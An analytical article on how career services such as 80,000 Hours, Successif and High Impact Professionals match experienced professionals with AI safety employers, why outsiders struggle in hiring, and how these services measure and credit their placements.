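Take 12 jobs that employers filled after a search. About six went to people who weren't in the database, so no improvement in the rubric would have found them. The other six went to people who were in it, but only about two of these were on the lists. So the searches passed over about four people whom employers went on to hire. (This assumes that nearly everyone on the lists comes from the database, though headhunters can add others.)

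80,000 Hours calls the breadth and quality of its candidate data its biggest constraint. Adding candidates would help with the first six jobs, but for the four people it passed over, it needs to know more about the candidates it already has. It says a CV often doesn't show how good someone's work was, where they do well, or which jobs they would consider.

The one in six figure is an imperfect measure of how well the lists work. An employer may hire a former colleague even though someone on its list is equally good. It may also hire someone from the list who had already applied, in which case the search made little difference.

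Still, the missing half weakens one of Kairos's reasons for concentrating on younger people, which is that 80,000 Hours already handles senior headhunting well. 80,000 Hours handles many searches, but it has relied on its own advising and job board to meet candidates, so there are probably many experienced outsiders it doesn't know about. The construction manager could improve her chances by applying for its advising, even if she mainly wants help from Successif.

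### Matching at Successif and High Impact Professionals

Successif works with a smaller group of candidates and knows them better. Its advisers have usually talked with them about salary, family and confidence, which don't appear on a CV. It connects advisees with jobs and training programs, a service it calls opportunity matching.

In its June 2023 introduction, Successif offered to headhunt for open jobs that are hard to fill and to find people for projects that an organization had never hired for because the work required unusual skills. The second service is a good use of experienced people because they can do work that no job board would have listed. For example, a think tank might have put off a study of how insurers could price AI accidents because nobody on its staff knows insurance, and an actuary advised by Successif could do it in three months.

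In a comment on the same introduction, HIP said it would be excited if Successif used HIP's directory to find candidates. That would have helped with Successif's main weakness as a headhunter, which is that its few hundred advisees will often not include the right person. Neither organization has said whether Successif used the directory.

Successif's concierge service for senior people is the least documented of its services. Its EA Forum profile mentions the service without explaining what it includes. The name suggests more personal attention and perhaps introductions to leaders in the field. Successif hasn't published how many people have used the service or what jobs they found, and it hasn't published separate results for its matching or headhunting. The advisees in its July 2025 stories got job offers from AI risk organizations, but the stories don't mention whether Successif made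 the introductions.

Besides referring people for open jobs, High Impact Professionals (HIP) keeps a list of program participants who want to volunteer their skills. Organizations can request this list. HIP assigns only a token value to each volunteer project when it estimates its own impact, which seems right, since a weekend spent on an organization's budget is worth far less than a year of running its finances. HIP hasn't published how many volunteers it has matched or how many of them later got paid jobs.

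### Impact Ops, Constellation and a one-person service

Impact Ops does more of the employer's work than the others. It looks for candidates, designs the hiring process, writes to applicants and helps with assessment. It reported in 2025 that it had supported more than 80 hiring rounds in its first two years, including rounds for three jobs at the Simon Institute, a Geneva nonprofit that works on the international governance of AI. It doesn't report how many of them ended in a hire.

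Only three of the eight client jobs that Musyimi listed in June 2026 were at organizations working on AI. The rest were in alternative proteins and lead poisoning prevention. One of the AI jobs was director of operations at ERA, a Cambridge organization that trains people to work on AI risks, with a salary of £80,000 to £100,000. The construction manager might get a job like this.

Impact Ops' advert from the same month, *Senior Recruitment Specialist*, describes a small pool of AI safety candidates, most of whom aren't looking for a job. The recruiter would also have to compare nonprofit salaries with offers from the leading AI companies. A recruiter can't do much about a gap of several hundred thousand dollars, but may find someone who has already decided to accept lower pay.

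Constellation, the AI safety workspace, has its own matchmakers. Its *Talent Mobilization Lead* describes a job split between finding promising people and placing them through advice, matchmaking and personal introductions to employers. By April 2026, Constellation was seeking someone more senior. Its *Talent Mobilization Program Lead* (2026) asks for at least seven years of experience, and the job includes managing a team and sharing information with 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact. The work covers fellows moving to AI companies, academics moving into safety research, and people leaving industry for policy. Constellation hasn't published placement figures for this work.

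One person can also match candidates to employers by hand. In summer 2026, a Generator Residency participant who writes the Fieldbuilder's Blog talked to about 100 people, 40% of whom had more than ten years of experience, and tried to match them to operations jobs. The participant tracked about 200 open jobs in the field, of which only about 110 were fully open to the public. After about three weeks, the participant had sent employers about 60 referrals. Few had led to offers, but it was too early to judge the results. If nearly half of the open jobs are hard for outsiders to find, a matchmaker could tell candidates about many jobs they would otherwise miss.

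The need is clearest for senior operations jobs. By the same writer's rough count in mid-July, only 7 of 27 searches for such jobs over the previous six months had led to a hire, though some of the others did in the following month.

### Who pays

These services are free for candidates. Donors fund the matching at 80,000 Hours, Successif and HIP, and employers get lists and referrals free. Successif's main backer is Open Philanthropy. HIP began in 2021 with $100,000 from Charity Entrepreneurship. According to the EA Forum, it received $320,000 the next year from the Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Constellation is a nonprofit whose adverts mention no fee for employers, so donors presumably pay there too.

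Impact Ops charges its clients fees, which brought in more than $1 million over its first two years. Apart from a startup loan, it hasn't relied on fundraising. A 2025 version of its *Senior Recruitment Specialist* advert mentions negotiating "progressive fee structures", which probably means that larger or richer clients pay more. Many of its clients are funded by grants, so donors often pay the fees indirectly.

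Commercial recruiters usually charge a contingency fee, which the employer pays only if it hires someone the recruiter found. HeadhuntedAI, a commercial recruiter for AI jobs, offers contingency fees for permanent posts and promises a replacement if the hire doesn't work out in the first six months. For senior searches it charges a retainer, meaning the client pays for the search itself.

A contingency fee rewards recruiters for filling posts, with little regard to which posts matter most. If the fee were 20% of the first year's salary, filling a $300,000 post at an AI company would earn $60,000, while filling a $90,000 post at a nonprofit would earn $18,000. The nonprofit post may well take longer to fill, because the candidate has to understand AI risk and accept lower pay. Recruiters paid this way would tend to neglect the employers that 80,000 Hours most wants to help.

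Grant funding removes this problem and is cheap. At £109,000 a year, the top London salary for the job, five hours of a headhunter's time cost about £300. If one search in 50 led to a hire, the headhunter's pay would come to £15,000 per hire, while a commercial recruiter charging a 20% fee would receive £20,000 for filling a £100,000 job. The estimate leaves out managers, software and the cost of building the database, and the commercial recruiter does more for the money. But donor-funded search looks reasonable even at a low success rate.

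The drawback of a free service is that it's harder to tell how much employers want the help. Paying £20,000 is clear evidence that they do, but an employer that pays nothing may ask for a list and barely read it. The 2,000 contacts in a quarter suggest that employers do use the lists. 80,000 Hours also gets more requests than it can handle, so its staff choose which employers to help first, based on their own judgment rather than on what employers can pay. This is fine if the staff are right about which organizations matter.

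### Serving candidates and employers at once

80,000 Hours puts advising, headhunting and the job board in one team. Successif also serves both candidates and employers. This usually causes no trouble, since a good match benefits both, but in several situations the service has to choose between their interests.

A conflict of interest arises when a candidate already works for an employer the service helps. The Fieldbuilder's Blog describes helping a handful of people leave jobs they were unhappy in at AI safety organizations while asking hiring managers across the field for openings. This was good for the people who left, and possibly for the field, but an organization that lost its only operations manager this way might stop sending the service its openings.

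Candidate information is hard to handle because headhunters want to know things that candidates may have told an adviser in confidence, such as whether they are thinking of leaving their job, would move to Washington, or have doubts about the whole field. 80,000 Hours wants its database to record more about people's interests and the jobs they would consider, and to draw on people or programs that know their work. It also sensibly expects staff to be able to say where each piece of information came from and whether they would be comfortable explaining its use to the person concerned. Candidates would be wise to ask an adviser what goes into the database before discussing personal matters.

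Unlike a pure headhunter, Successif coaches advisees through mock interviews and may then recommend them to employers. The adviser likes the candidate and wants the move to work, so may judge them generously. Telling the employer about the coaching would mostly fix this.

Funders also put pressure on services that report placements, which get no credit for telling someone with three children and a good salary to stay in their job, even if that is the best advice. Impact Ops is simpler to deal with because it works for the employer, and candidates can treat it accordingly. A later copy of its recruiter advert describes a pledge to give 50% of its proceeds to nonprofits. This reduces the reward for chasing fees, but Impact Ops still doesn't represent the candidate.

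### AI shortlists and unusual careers

When 80,000 Hours runs a search, a human reviews at most about 2% of the database. A candidate the system ranks 800th won't be considered unless the headhunter happens to remember them.

This could hurt people who have changed fields. The construction manager's CV lists no AI organizations, and a system that compares her with typical heads of operations in AI safety may rank her below a 27-year-old who ran two fellowships. The way 80,000 Hours improves its searches could make this worse. Its *Headhunting Product Specialist* describes testing new rubrics on old searches to see which best match the hiring manager's feedback. If managers have tended to dismiss outsiders, a rubric chosen to match their feedback will score outsiders low too.

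A tired person skimming 16,000 profiles would rely on familiar job titles and employers, or more likely wouldn't get through them all. A language model can process every profile in full and might flag that getting rival contractors to finish on time is similar to a research manager's work. The product specialist may also write notes on which jobs a candidate would suit, which could help people whose CVs don't use the field's usual terms.

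Nobody has published evidence on which effect is larger in this field, but 80,000 Hours could find out fairly easily. It estimates that about a third of the people hired after its searches were in the database but not on the list. It could check whether those people had changed fields more often than the hires it did list.

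## What happens when experienced candidates reach employers

Advisers and headhunters can get someone as far as an application or an introduction, but the employer decides what happens next, and many experienced people get no further. The most detailed evidence comes from two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety and interviewed 25 people in 2026 about why it was so hard.

Eighteen of the 25 interviewees were experienced professionals making a serious effort to enter the field. The other seven led AI safety organizations or worked on finding and matching talent. The candidates had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields that included law, government, health care and technology. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. The interviewers looked for recurring themes in the interviews, mostly by hand, and counted how many people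 raised each one.

Most of the candidates came to the interviewers through the interviewers' earlier article, which argued that outsiders had no reliable way in. A lawyer who had found an AI policy job in six weeks would have had little reason to reply to it. The interviewers also didn't separate candidates who had found work from those still looking, and they acknowledge that doing so might change their findings. So the interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

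### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Reviewers in the field spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, so reading all 670 once would take between six and 56 hours. The person who reviews the construction manager's application has probably never heard of her employer and may spend only 30 seconds on it.

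Jobs can stay open for months despite the many applicants. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready for the next stage. But the fieldbuilders who describe a shortage of generalists say that often no more than five applicants meet the basic requirements. The two accounts may describe different jobs, since experienced generalists are scarcest for senior roles. Or the 20 may have had strong applications but done poorly in later stages.

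Some of this also happens in other fields. *It feels challenging to break through* (Munis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of recruiters find it harder to hire qualified people and 80% of job seekers feel unprepared to look for work. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a director at a small company that gave up on open applications because too many were written by AI.

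AI safety employers also rely heavily on people they already know. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, the fieldbuilder gergo (2025) guessed that employers fill 30% to 50% of paid jobs without a normal open round. They may instead ask contacts for names, or hire someone who is already a volunteer or contractor. Barnes, of the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed but thought the share depended on seniority. Barnes's impression was that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior ones.

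### Signals that employers can't read

A skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and didn't understand why. After going to an effective altruism conference, the same person told gergo, "Oh, I get it now." The applicant had lacked what gergo calls "context", meaning knowledge of the field's organizations, ideas, people and habits. It includes knowing what each group is trying to achieve, having read books such as *Superintelligence*, and recognizing terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

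Employers have reasons to want some of this, but they often test for it badly. Five of the interviewees on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that mainly measured familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. This can screen out newcomers who are seriously worried about AI and let through conference regulars who don't care much. One hiring manager who replied to gergo had what seems a fairer standard. They wanted people who had thought seriously about AI risk and accepted that powerful AI might come soon, but didn't mind whether candidates knew the phrase "takeoff speed".

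Employers also disagree about how much commitment matters. In the earlier round of interviews, some put it first because they thought they could teach the rest. Others put competence first, arguing that anyone who applies at the field's salaries has already shown some commitment. One organization might therefore see the construction manager as an obvious person to interview, while another might reject the same application immediately.

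Three organizations admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their credentials counted. Someone with about 15 years in digital products found that organizations couldn't think of a use for those skills. Another candidate was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would impress an employer. Several people told a public health worker who had spent most of their career in government that former government staff are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. But public health staff often have to act quickly on poor information.

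Age may also count against candidates. gergo expects hiring managers for senior jobs to prefer a less experienced person with more context, partly because they assume older people are less willing to change their minds. One reader reported often encountering bias against older people in effective altruism. Another, who had just turned 50, hadn't experienced it and had found people receptive. Rejecting someone for their age is illegal in many countries, and an interviewer who worries about stubbornness can ask any candidate about a time they changed their mind.

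### Eight stages in eight months

One senior interviewee spent eight months in an eight-stage hiring process for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which the interviewee considered more than another industry would ask for a more senior job. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then had a final interview with someone who didn't know what the candidate had submitted. The same candidate had also come across forms that were supposed to take half an hour but asked for several essays.

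The interviewers estimated how much time unsuccessful applicants spend applying. They assumed that 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, or 2,000 hours in total, of which 1,996 are spent by people who aren't hired. They then assumed that 90% of the applications are AI-written and took almost no effort. The remaining 50 people still spend 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, applying for one job. Applications for ten such jobs would take 2,000 hours.

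The few records available support the figure of four hours per application form. A man who later became operations director at MATS logged about 80 hours on 21 applications, or nearly four hours each. Someone who applied to 16 effective altruist organizations spent more than 100 hours, or over six hours each. But these averages include some later stages, which most of the 500 applicants would never reach. So the 2,000-hour figure is probably less conservative than the interviewers thought, while 200 hours looks reasonable.

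Not all of that time is wasted. Some employers pay for work tests, and candidates can reuse their answers. A larger pool may also produce a better hire, but readers of *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026) doubted that the improvement was worth it. One suggested closing applications for a job after about 70.

Whether a cap would work depends on how rare good candidates are. If 20 of 500 applicants could do the job well, a random 70 would include about three of them, and the chance of getting none is only about one in twenty. If just three of the 500 could do it, the chance of getting none is nearly two in three. A cap might therefore suit junior jobs with many good applicants, but it would be a bad idea for the senior jobs that employers find hardest to fill. It would also favor people who can apply the day an advert appears, which a parent with a demanding job usually can't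 do.

### The employers' side

A bad hire does more damage in a team of eight than in a company of 5,000. gergo adds that funders may take a firing as a sign of poor management, so employers would rather hire slowly than have to dismiss someone. One reader of Nick quoted a Google executive who preferred curious people to deep experts, but another pointed out that Google then had almost 50,000 staff and could take more risks on each hire.

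Résumés are also a poor guide. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations careers did badly in work trials, while someone with a less suitable background did excellently because they were thorough and set good priorities. Recruiters increasingly see résumés so closely tailored to the job advert that they can't be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. After a few such conversations, an employer will understandably put more trust in a colleague's recommendation.

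Some jobs do need knowledge of the field. Recruiters call these "soft" operations, such as running programs or developing talent, as opposed to "hard" operations such as finance and law. An experienced manager who doesn't know what the field lacks could efficiently run a program it doesn't need.

Some hiring managers are wary of senior outsiders because they have hired such people and regretted it. A reader who defended these managers on the EA Forum argued that critics should take their experiences seriously. Rejecting someone early also saves that person time. The same reader thought it was hard to tell candidates politely that they didn't fit a culture, and that explaining the problem might help the next candidate hide it.

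These are good reasons to test people carefully, but they don't justify eight months for a job managing a small team. One commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that firms there accept the occasional bad hire and worry more about leaving a job empty. An AI safety organization that expects dangerous systems within a few years should worry about empty jobs even more. The disappointing work trials are also a reason to test people on real tasks sooner, instead of adding essays and interviews. Both sides would learn a lot from a paid contract of a few weeks. This would suit freelancers better than the construction manager, who can't leave her job for a trial but could do a small project in the evenings.

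Nick argued that a field facing an emergency would hire quickly and be willing to train people who weren't a perfect fit, as technology companies did during the pandemic. This is a fair challenge to the field's rhetoric, but many of those companies laid off thousands of people soon afterward, and a small nonprofit that did the same might not survive.

### Two attempts to get in

The man who became operations director at MATS was 57 in 2023 and had last applied for a job in 1994. He had 30 years of experience, the last 20 at an urban planning consultancy. From late 2023 to the end of 2024 he spent about 740 hours on changing careers, roughly two-thirds of them on learning and meeting people. He had more than 130 one-to-one conversations.

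He sent 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025. In those four months he also did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510, and had eight interviews with five organizations. He counted 50 rejections before MATS hired him.

Advising helped him mainly because an adviser at Successif suggested a conference in London that he would otherwise have skipped. There he met the founders of a program for starting AI safety organizations, and through the program he met people who gave him volunteer and contract work. When he applied to MATS, its directors already knew of the groups he had worked with. He also took part in HIP's cohort program and spoke with advisers at 80,000 Hours and at Consultants for Impact, which helps consultants change careers. He thinks the combination mattered, though he doubts that every part was essential.

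He says his core skills barely changed in those two years, but he gained knowledge of the field and people in it who would vouch for him. In the earlier interviews, one organization described hiring a senior professional with no AI safety experience who picked up enough context in weeks and greatly improved how the organization ran. People can apparently pick up context in a job much faster than they can convince an employer from outside that they have it.

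He also had savings, a supportive family and part-time work. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes an attempt with less to fall back on. Marais, a freelance web designer, volunteered for two AI safety organizations, redesigning the events page for one and the whole website for the other. Commercial work paid the bills, though Marais treated it like a side project. After six months, the volunteer projects were nearly finished and Marais had promising leads but no contract.

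Seven of the candidates interviewed eventually could no longer justify or sustain the effort. Five had put their energy into their own projects, such as consultancies, and three more were considering it. Only three mentioned getting a transition grant or a paid fellowship. One candidate described the field as having "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

Some people have to leave the field for financial reasons. A reader of Marais reported that a career mentor was leaving because of family obligations and the need to earn an income.

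### What advisers can fix

Lack of context is the easiest problem for an adviser to deal with, and part of the solution is explaining each side's terms to the other. Four interviewees complained that the field's job titles didn't match those used elsewhere. An adviser who reads these adverts every week can explain the titles and help the construction manager describe her projects in terms a 29-year-old research director will understand.

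Advisers should also check that their advice matches what employers want. People kept telling Marais to write publicly to show commitment. A hiring manager looking for generalists replied that candidates should show success at the work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. Recruiters were a possible exception, because writing about recruitment may be one of the better ways to show skill at it.

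Services could also be franker about the odds. One reader of Nick compared the field's appeals for talent to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Another doubted that anyone could advertise the odds without putting off the few people employers need. This is much less of a problem in a private advising call, where an adviser can tell the construction manager that one successful candidate needed 51 applications and help her decide, before she gives up her salary, how many months to try for.

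Advisers cannot shorten an employer's eight-stage hiring process, or make the employer pay candidates for work tests and brief its interviewers. In eight accounts from the interviews, experienced candidates were assessed by people who were still learning to evaluate their kind of work. Some of these assessors were early in their own careers, and some relied on AI-written questions. Employers could borrow an experienced finance director or communications head from another organization for an hour to help assess candidates.

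Seven interviewees wanted more feedback, which employers also have to provide. Giving it needn't take long. One recruiter hiring a director for a fieldbuilding organization sent the same email to every candidate rejected early. It listed what the strongest applicants had in common and why others had been rejected. Some had impressive careers but no fieldbuilding experience, and others wanted to work on AI ethics instead of catastrophic risk. Several candidates were grateful for the email.

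Feedback from candidates to employers is harder to get. One interviewee held back criticism of an organization because it also acted as a reference and was close to other possible employers. The interviewers wondered whether an intermediary could collect candidates' comments and pass them on in aggregate. Successif or HIP could do this, since each hears from many people who have been through the same hiring rounds. They would have to be tactful, because they also need those employers to keep hiring their candidates.

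## How a placement is counted and credited

Suppose the construction manager finishes HIP's program and gives it the top rating. She then runs a free planning workshop for a small nonprofit, and eight months later she becomes head of operations at an organization that tests AI systems. HIP could report her as a satisfied participant, as someone taking steps toward a new career, or as a career transition. Even she may not know whether HIP caused the move, because without the program a friend might have introduced her to the same employer a month later.

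Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, but it provides little information about jobs and can stay high when the service has problems. When 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about its job board in 2025, the median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as the year before, even though the board was sending employers more weak candidates.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported in one announcement that 76 of 359 participants had moved into new high-impact careers and another 167 were "taking steps" toward one. In a second announcement about the same participants, it gave the figures as 79 and 160. "Taking steps" is a broad category that includes skilled volunteering. HIP is right to report the two groups separately, because together they make up about two-thirds of participants, roughly three times the share who had changed careers.

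A new job is easier to verify, but the count depends on which jobs qualify. When HIP raised money for its program in 2024, the donor Neel Nanda was impressed by the share of participants who had moved but wanted to know what HIP meant by "high-impact". The definition made a large difference in *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022), a randomized study of two programs run by Dare IT, a Polish organization that helps women move into technology. Four months after its mentoring program ended, 47% of the mentored women had a new job, compared with 42% of similar women without a mentor, a gap that could easily be chance. But 42% of the mentored women had a new job in technology, compared with 29% of the others. Mentoring mostly changed which jobs women got, an effect that a count of all new jobs would not show.

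### HIP's formula

HIP goes further than most services by trying to estimate how much of each move it caused. High Impact Professionals described the method briefly in a 2025 memo. For each participant who changes careers, and each person hired through its directory, it estimates how much good the role does in a year, adjusts for two counterfactuals, and adds up the result over 2.5 years, or over the length of the contract if that is shorter. It counts nothing after 2.5 years, to be conservative. As a formula:

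Credited impact = annual impact of the role × individual counterfactual × program counterfactual × years counted

HIP's memo names the two counterfactuals without defining them. "Adjust for" most naturally means multiplying by a fraction between 0 and 1. The program counterfactual is presumably the chance that the person would not have made the move without HIP. The individual counterfactual could compare the new job with what the person would otherwise have done, or compare the person with whoever else the employer would have hired.

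As an invented example, suppose the manager's new role does $60,000 worth of good a year, the individual counterfactual is 0.5 and the program counterfactual is 0.4. HIP would credit itself with $60,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.5 = $30,000, compared with $150,000 without the two counterfactual adjustments.

The unclear definition of the individual counterfactual affects how much credit HIP receives. Suppose the employer's second choice would have done half as much good as the manager, and that she used to give $10,000 a year to charity from her construction salary but can no longer afford to. If the individual counterfactual compares her with the second choice, it is 0.5 and HIP's credit is $30,000. If it compares her new job with her previous donations, it is about 0.83 and the credit is $50,000. Accounting for both, the gain is $20,000 a year and the credit is $20,000.

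Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor HIP knows least about matters most. The table changes one factor at a time. The low and high values are guesses at what a reasonable evaluator might choose.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual impact of the role | $60,000 | $20,000 gives $10,000 | $180,000 gives $90,000 |
| Individual counterfactual | 0.5 | 0.25 gives $15,000 | 0.9 gives $54,000 |
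| Program counterfactual | 0.4 | 0.1 gives $7,500 | 0.8 gives $60,000 |
| Years counted | 2.5 | 0.5 gives $6,000 | 2.5 (the cap) gives $30,000 |

The annual impact has the widest range, closely followed by the program counterfactual, and is the only factor with no upper limit. Even if both counterfactuals were 1, HIP could get at most $150,000 in credit for a role valued at $60,000 a year, so a larger credit requires a higher estimate of the role's annual impact.

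That opinion is hard to check. One way is to ask employers how much money they would give up to keep someone they hired. An older EA Forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, explains why the answers can mislead. Employers in the survey it discusses were valuing typical recent hires, whom they had already found, trained and learned to trust. A future hire takes up senior staff time and may not work out. For AI risk work, the estimate also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the job makes one less likely. A job that mainly helped an AI company move faster could have negative value, and placing someone in it would then count against the service.

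HIP also counts things other than the job itself. Besides the token value for volunteer projects, it adds a little to each directory hire for the employer's saved time and an earlier start date. For giving pledges, it uses figures from Giving What We Can, the nonprofit that runs the pledges. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* estimates that the average person who pledges 10% of their income donates about $100,000 before retiring. It reduces this to about $15,000 because later donations are worth less, some money goes to weaker charities, and people would have made some of the gifts anyway.

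HIP combines the value of pledges and career changes in one headline figure. The pledge portion is donations that charities can expect to receive, while the career portion is someone's judgment of what the work is worth. A funder would learn more from seeing the two separately.

### Following people up

HIP's six-monthly reminders help it learn of job changes that come well after the program ends. But the longer HIP waits, the more it also counts moves that would have happened anyway. In the Polish mentoring study, the share of mentored women with a technology job rose from 42% at four months to 61% at twelve, while the share among women without a mentor rose from 29% to 46%. The gap persisted, so the benefit lasted, but mentoring accounted for about 31% of the mentored women's technology jobs at four months and about 25% at twelve. HIP should probably use a lower program counterfactual for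 a move it hears about two years later than for one that happens within weeks.

Following up with people also lets a service correct its count. In its 2025 year-end account, High Impact Professionals reported removing a small number of transitions that "did not ultimately materialise". This sounds more like jobs that fell through than jobs that ended early. For early departures, HIP would need to reduce the years counted, since someone who leaves a permanent job after ten months has not done 2.5 years of work. But HIP gets no credit for the second half of a five-year stay, so the cap could easily make up for some early departures.

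### What 80,000 Hours learned about taking credit

Several years earlier, 80,000 Hours used a similar approach, rating each change of career plan on a scale where the best changes scored 100 or more. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, then contacted some of the people who had made the top-rated changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them described a significantly smaller role for the organization than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

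When 80,000 Hours investigated the ratings again, it found that five career changes that had scored 100 or more no longer met its standard. It concluded that it had been too optimistic about how easily it could cause a lasting career change, especially for people with ties to effective altruism, because the community often helps people change careers by other routes. HIP has reason for the same concern, because it looks for applicants who share the movement's outlook. In the invented example, lowering the program counterfactual from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut the credit to $15,000.

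80,000 Hours had also overvalued what it called speed-ups, where advice brings forward a change that would have happened anyway. It hadn't properly counted the skills and contacts people would have gained in the meantime. If HIP only gets the manager into AI risk work a year sooner, it should count one year, minus the value of what another year in construction would have taught her.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time staff member's year building two systems for assessing career changes. One examines the most valuable changes in depth, using a template that asks what else influenced the person. The other applies simple criteria to many more people. In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted anyone who had taken a different job or graduate course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without its help. Someone who barely meets this standard counts as one full change, so 100 such people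 would represent about 30 moves that 80,000 Hours caused. HIP's method handles this better because it multiplies by that probability.

But a better formula doesn't help much if the probability is wrong, and participants may overstate a service's role when its own staff ask. They are grateful, and the call they had before getting the job comes to mind more easily than one they might have had with someone else. HIP's memo doesn't mention an outside check. HIP could get one cheaply by paying an independent interviewer to call 20 people who made its most valuable transitions.

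80,000 Hours now learns about many placements by asking employers. Its 2025 job board survey found about 181 placements, though its placement data include fellowships, contracts, volunteer positions and scholarships as well as jobs. An applicant who came through the board might have seen the same advert elsewhere. For headhunting, it tracks "strong new leads", people a hiring manager hadn't known about and then contacted. This is a good early measure because it excludes candidates the employer already had in mind and can be counted before anyone is hired.

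Successif's July 2025 account of its advising gives the number of sessions and people, along with success stories, but no method for deciding how much of each move to credit to the advising. The stories are useful to someone wondering what a career change is like, but a donor can't use them to estimate the advising's effect.

### The runner-up

If the manager gets the job, the employer's second choice doesn't. Her contribution to that employer is the difference between what she does in the job and what the second choice would have done. People in the effective altruism movement call this problem replaceability.

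In Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026), Keyur Doolabh, an emergency doctor in Australia, explains that another doctor would have seen the same patients, so the real benefit of his work was that they waited perhaps 20 minutes less. This was a reason to leave, and he went on to co-found a charity that works on syphilis in pregnancy. But the same reasoning applies to the job someone moves into. If 20 people could run operations at an AI safety nonprofit about equally well, placing one of them there achieves little.

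If the manager would do $60,000 worth of good a year and the runner-up $45,000, the individual counterfactual is 0.25. If there is no acceptable runner-up, and without her the employer would search for another year before finding someone who does $45,000 worth a year, she adds $60,000 in the first year and $15,000 a year for the next 18 months. That is $82,500 of the $150,000 worth of good she does over those two and a half years, so the counterfactual rises to 0.55.

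Tony Gao, a donor to High Impact Professionals' (HIP) program, suspected that more good candidates wanted high-impact jobs than there were jobs, so a program that produced more candidates was subsidizing an oversupply. HIP replied that employers hiring mid-career and senior people often find the top candidate significantly stronger than the next, and that some of its participants create jobs by founding organizations. Another donor thought the surplus was mainly of people in their twenties.

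HIP has an obvious interest in this answer, but it fits the evidence on senior operations jobs, where most searches in one count ended without a hire. It is less convincing for junior roles with hundreds of plausible applicants. A service could reasonably use a much higher individual counterfactual for a chief operating officer than for a program assistant.

Some placements have no runner-up because the job didn't exist before. In a 2024 appeal, High Impact Professionals (HIP) described a participant who became a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy, working on risk forecasting and scenario planning, which the office had not previously planned to explore. The program counterfactual is still in doubt, since the participant had worked in AI safety before taking a three-year break and might have returned without HIP's support. The participant called that support pivotal to restarting the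 job search.

A service can also help an employer without changing whom it hires. *Specific reactions to the evaluation of Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round*, a forum comment on measuring the effects of hiring advice, counts the difference between the people hired and those who would otherwise have been chosen, plus staff time saved and jobs filled sooner. HIP records the time saved and the earlier start for directory hires, and finds them usually small relative to the impact of the role. But if the manager starts three months earlier than the runner-up could have, the earlier start is worth $15,000, as much as a full year of doing the job better than the runner-up would have.

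A placement's effect also depends on what the runner-up does next. If they take another AI safety job and displace another candidate, who then does the same, the effect passes along a chain of employers. The field gains a worker only if an employer somewhere along the chain fills a post that would have stayed empty or creates a new one. Otherwise, the benefit is limited to better matches between people and jobs.

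### Displacement in a French experiment

Economists call it displacement when a program helps its participants get jobs at other people's expense. Ordinary evaluations usually can't detect it because they compare participants with people who got no help, and those people may be doing worse because participants got jobs they would otherwise have had.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in France to measure displacement (*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). They studied job-placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labor markets, such as cities. They randomly set the share of eligible job seekers in each market who would get help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose the individuals. Their slides, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), describe this kind of counseling as help with writing a résumé, finding and answering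 job offers, and preparing for interviews, which is close to the practical part of Successif's calls.

An invented example with two cities of 100 job seekers each shows why the researchers needed both draws. In the city without the program, 20 people find stable jobs. In the other, 50 people get help and 12 of them find stable jobs, as do 8 of the 50 who get no help. A researcher who looked only at the second city would report that help raised the success rate from 16% to 24%. But the total is 20 in both cities. The harm to people who got no help appears only when the researcher compares their 16% success rate with the 20% rate in the city without the program.

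Crépon and colleagues found that eight months after the program began offering help, people assigned to it were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help, especially in weak labor markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the program had very little net benefit.

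AI risk work resembles the French markets in some ways. It is a small market in which educated people compete for the same openings, and interview coaching doesn't create more of them. A service that got ten people into popular fellowships by improving their applications may just have taken those places from ten other applicants.

The comparison is weaker for senior jobs that employers can't fill, where a good new candidate may displace nobody. The French program also had a different aim. It was meant to reduce unemployment, so replacing one unemployed graduate with another achieved nothing. AI safety employers care who does the work, so a better hire is a gain even if someone else loses out, and that person may already have a good job. Displacement is therefore probably a smaller problem for experienced people entering AI risk work than it was in France, but nobody has measured it.

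### Several services, one job

The man who became operations director at MATS had dealt with Successif, HIP, 80,000 Hours and Consultants for Impact. If each listed him as a success, a funder who added up their figures would count the same placement four times.

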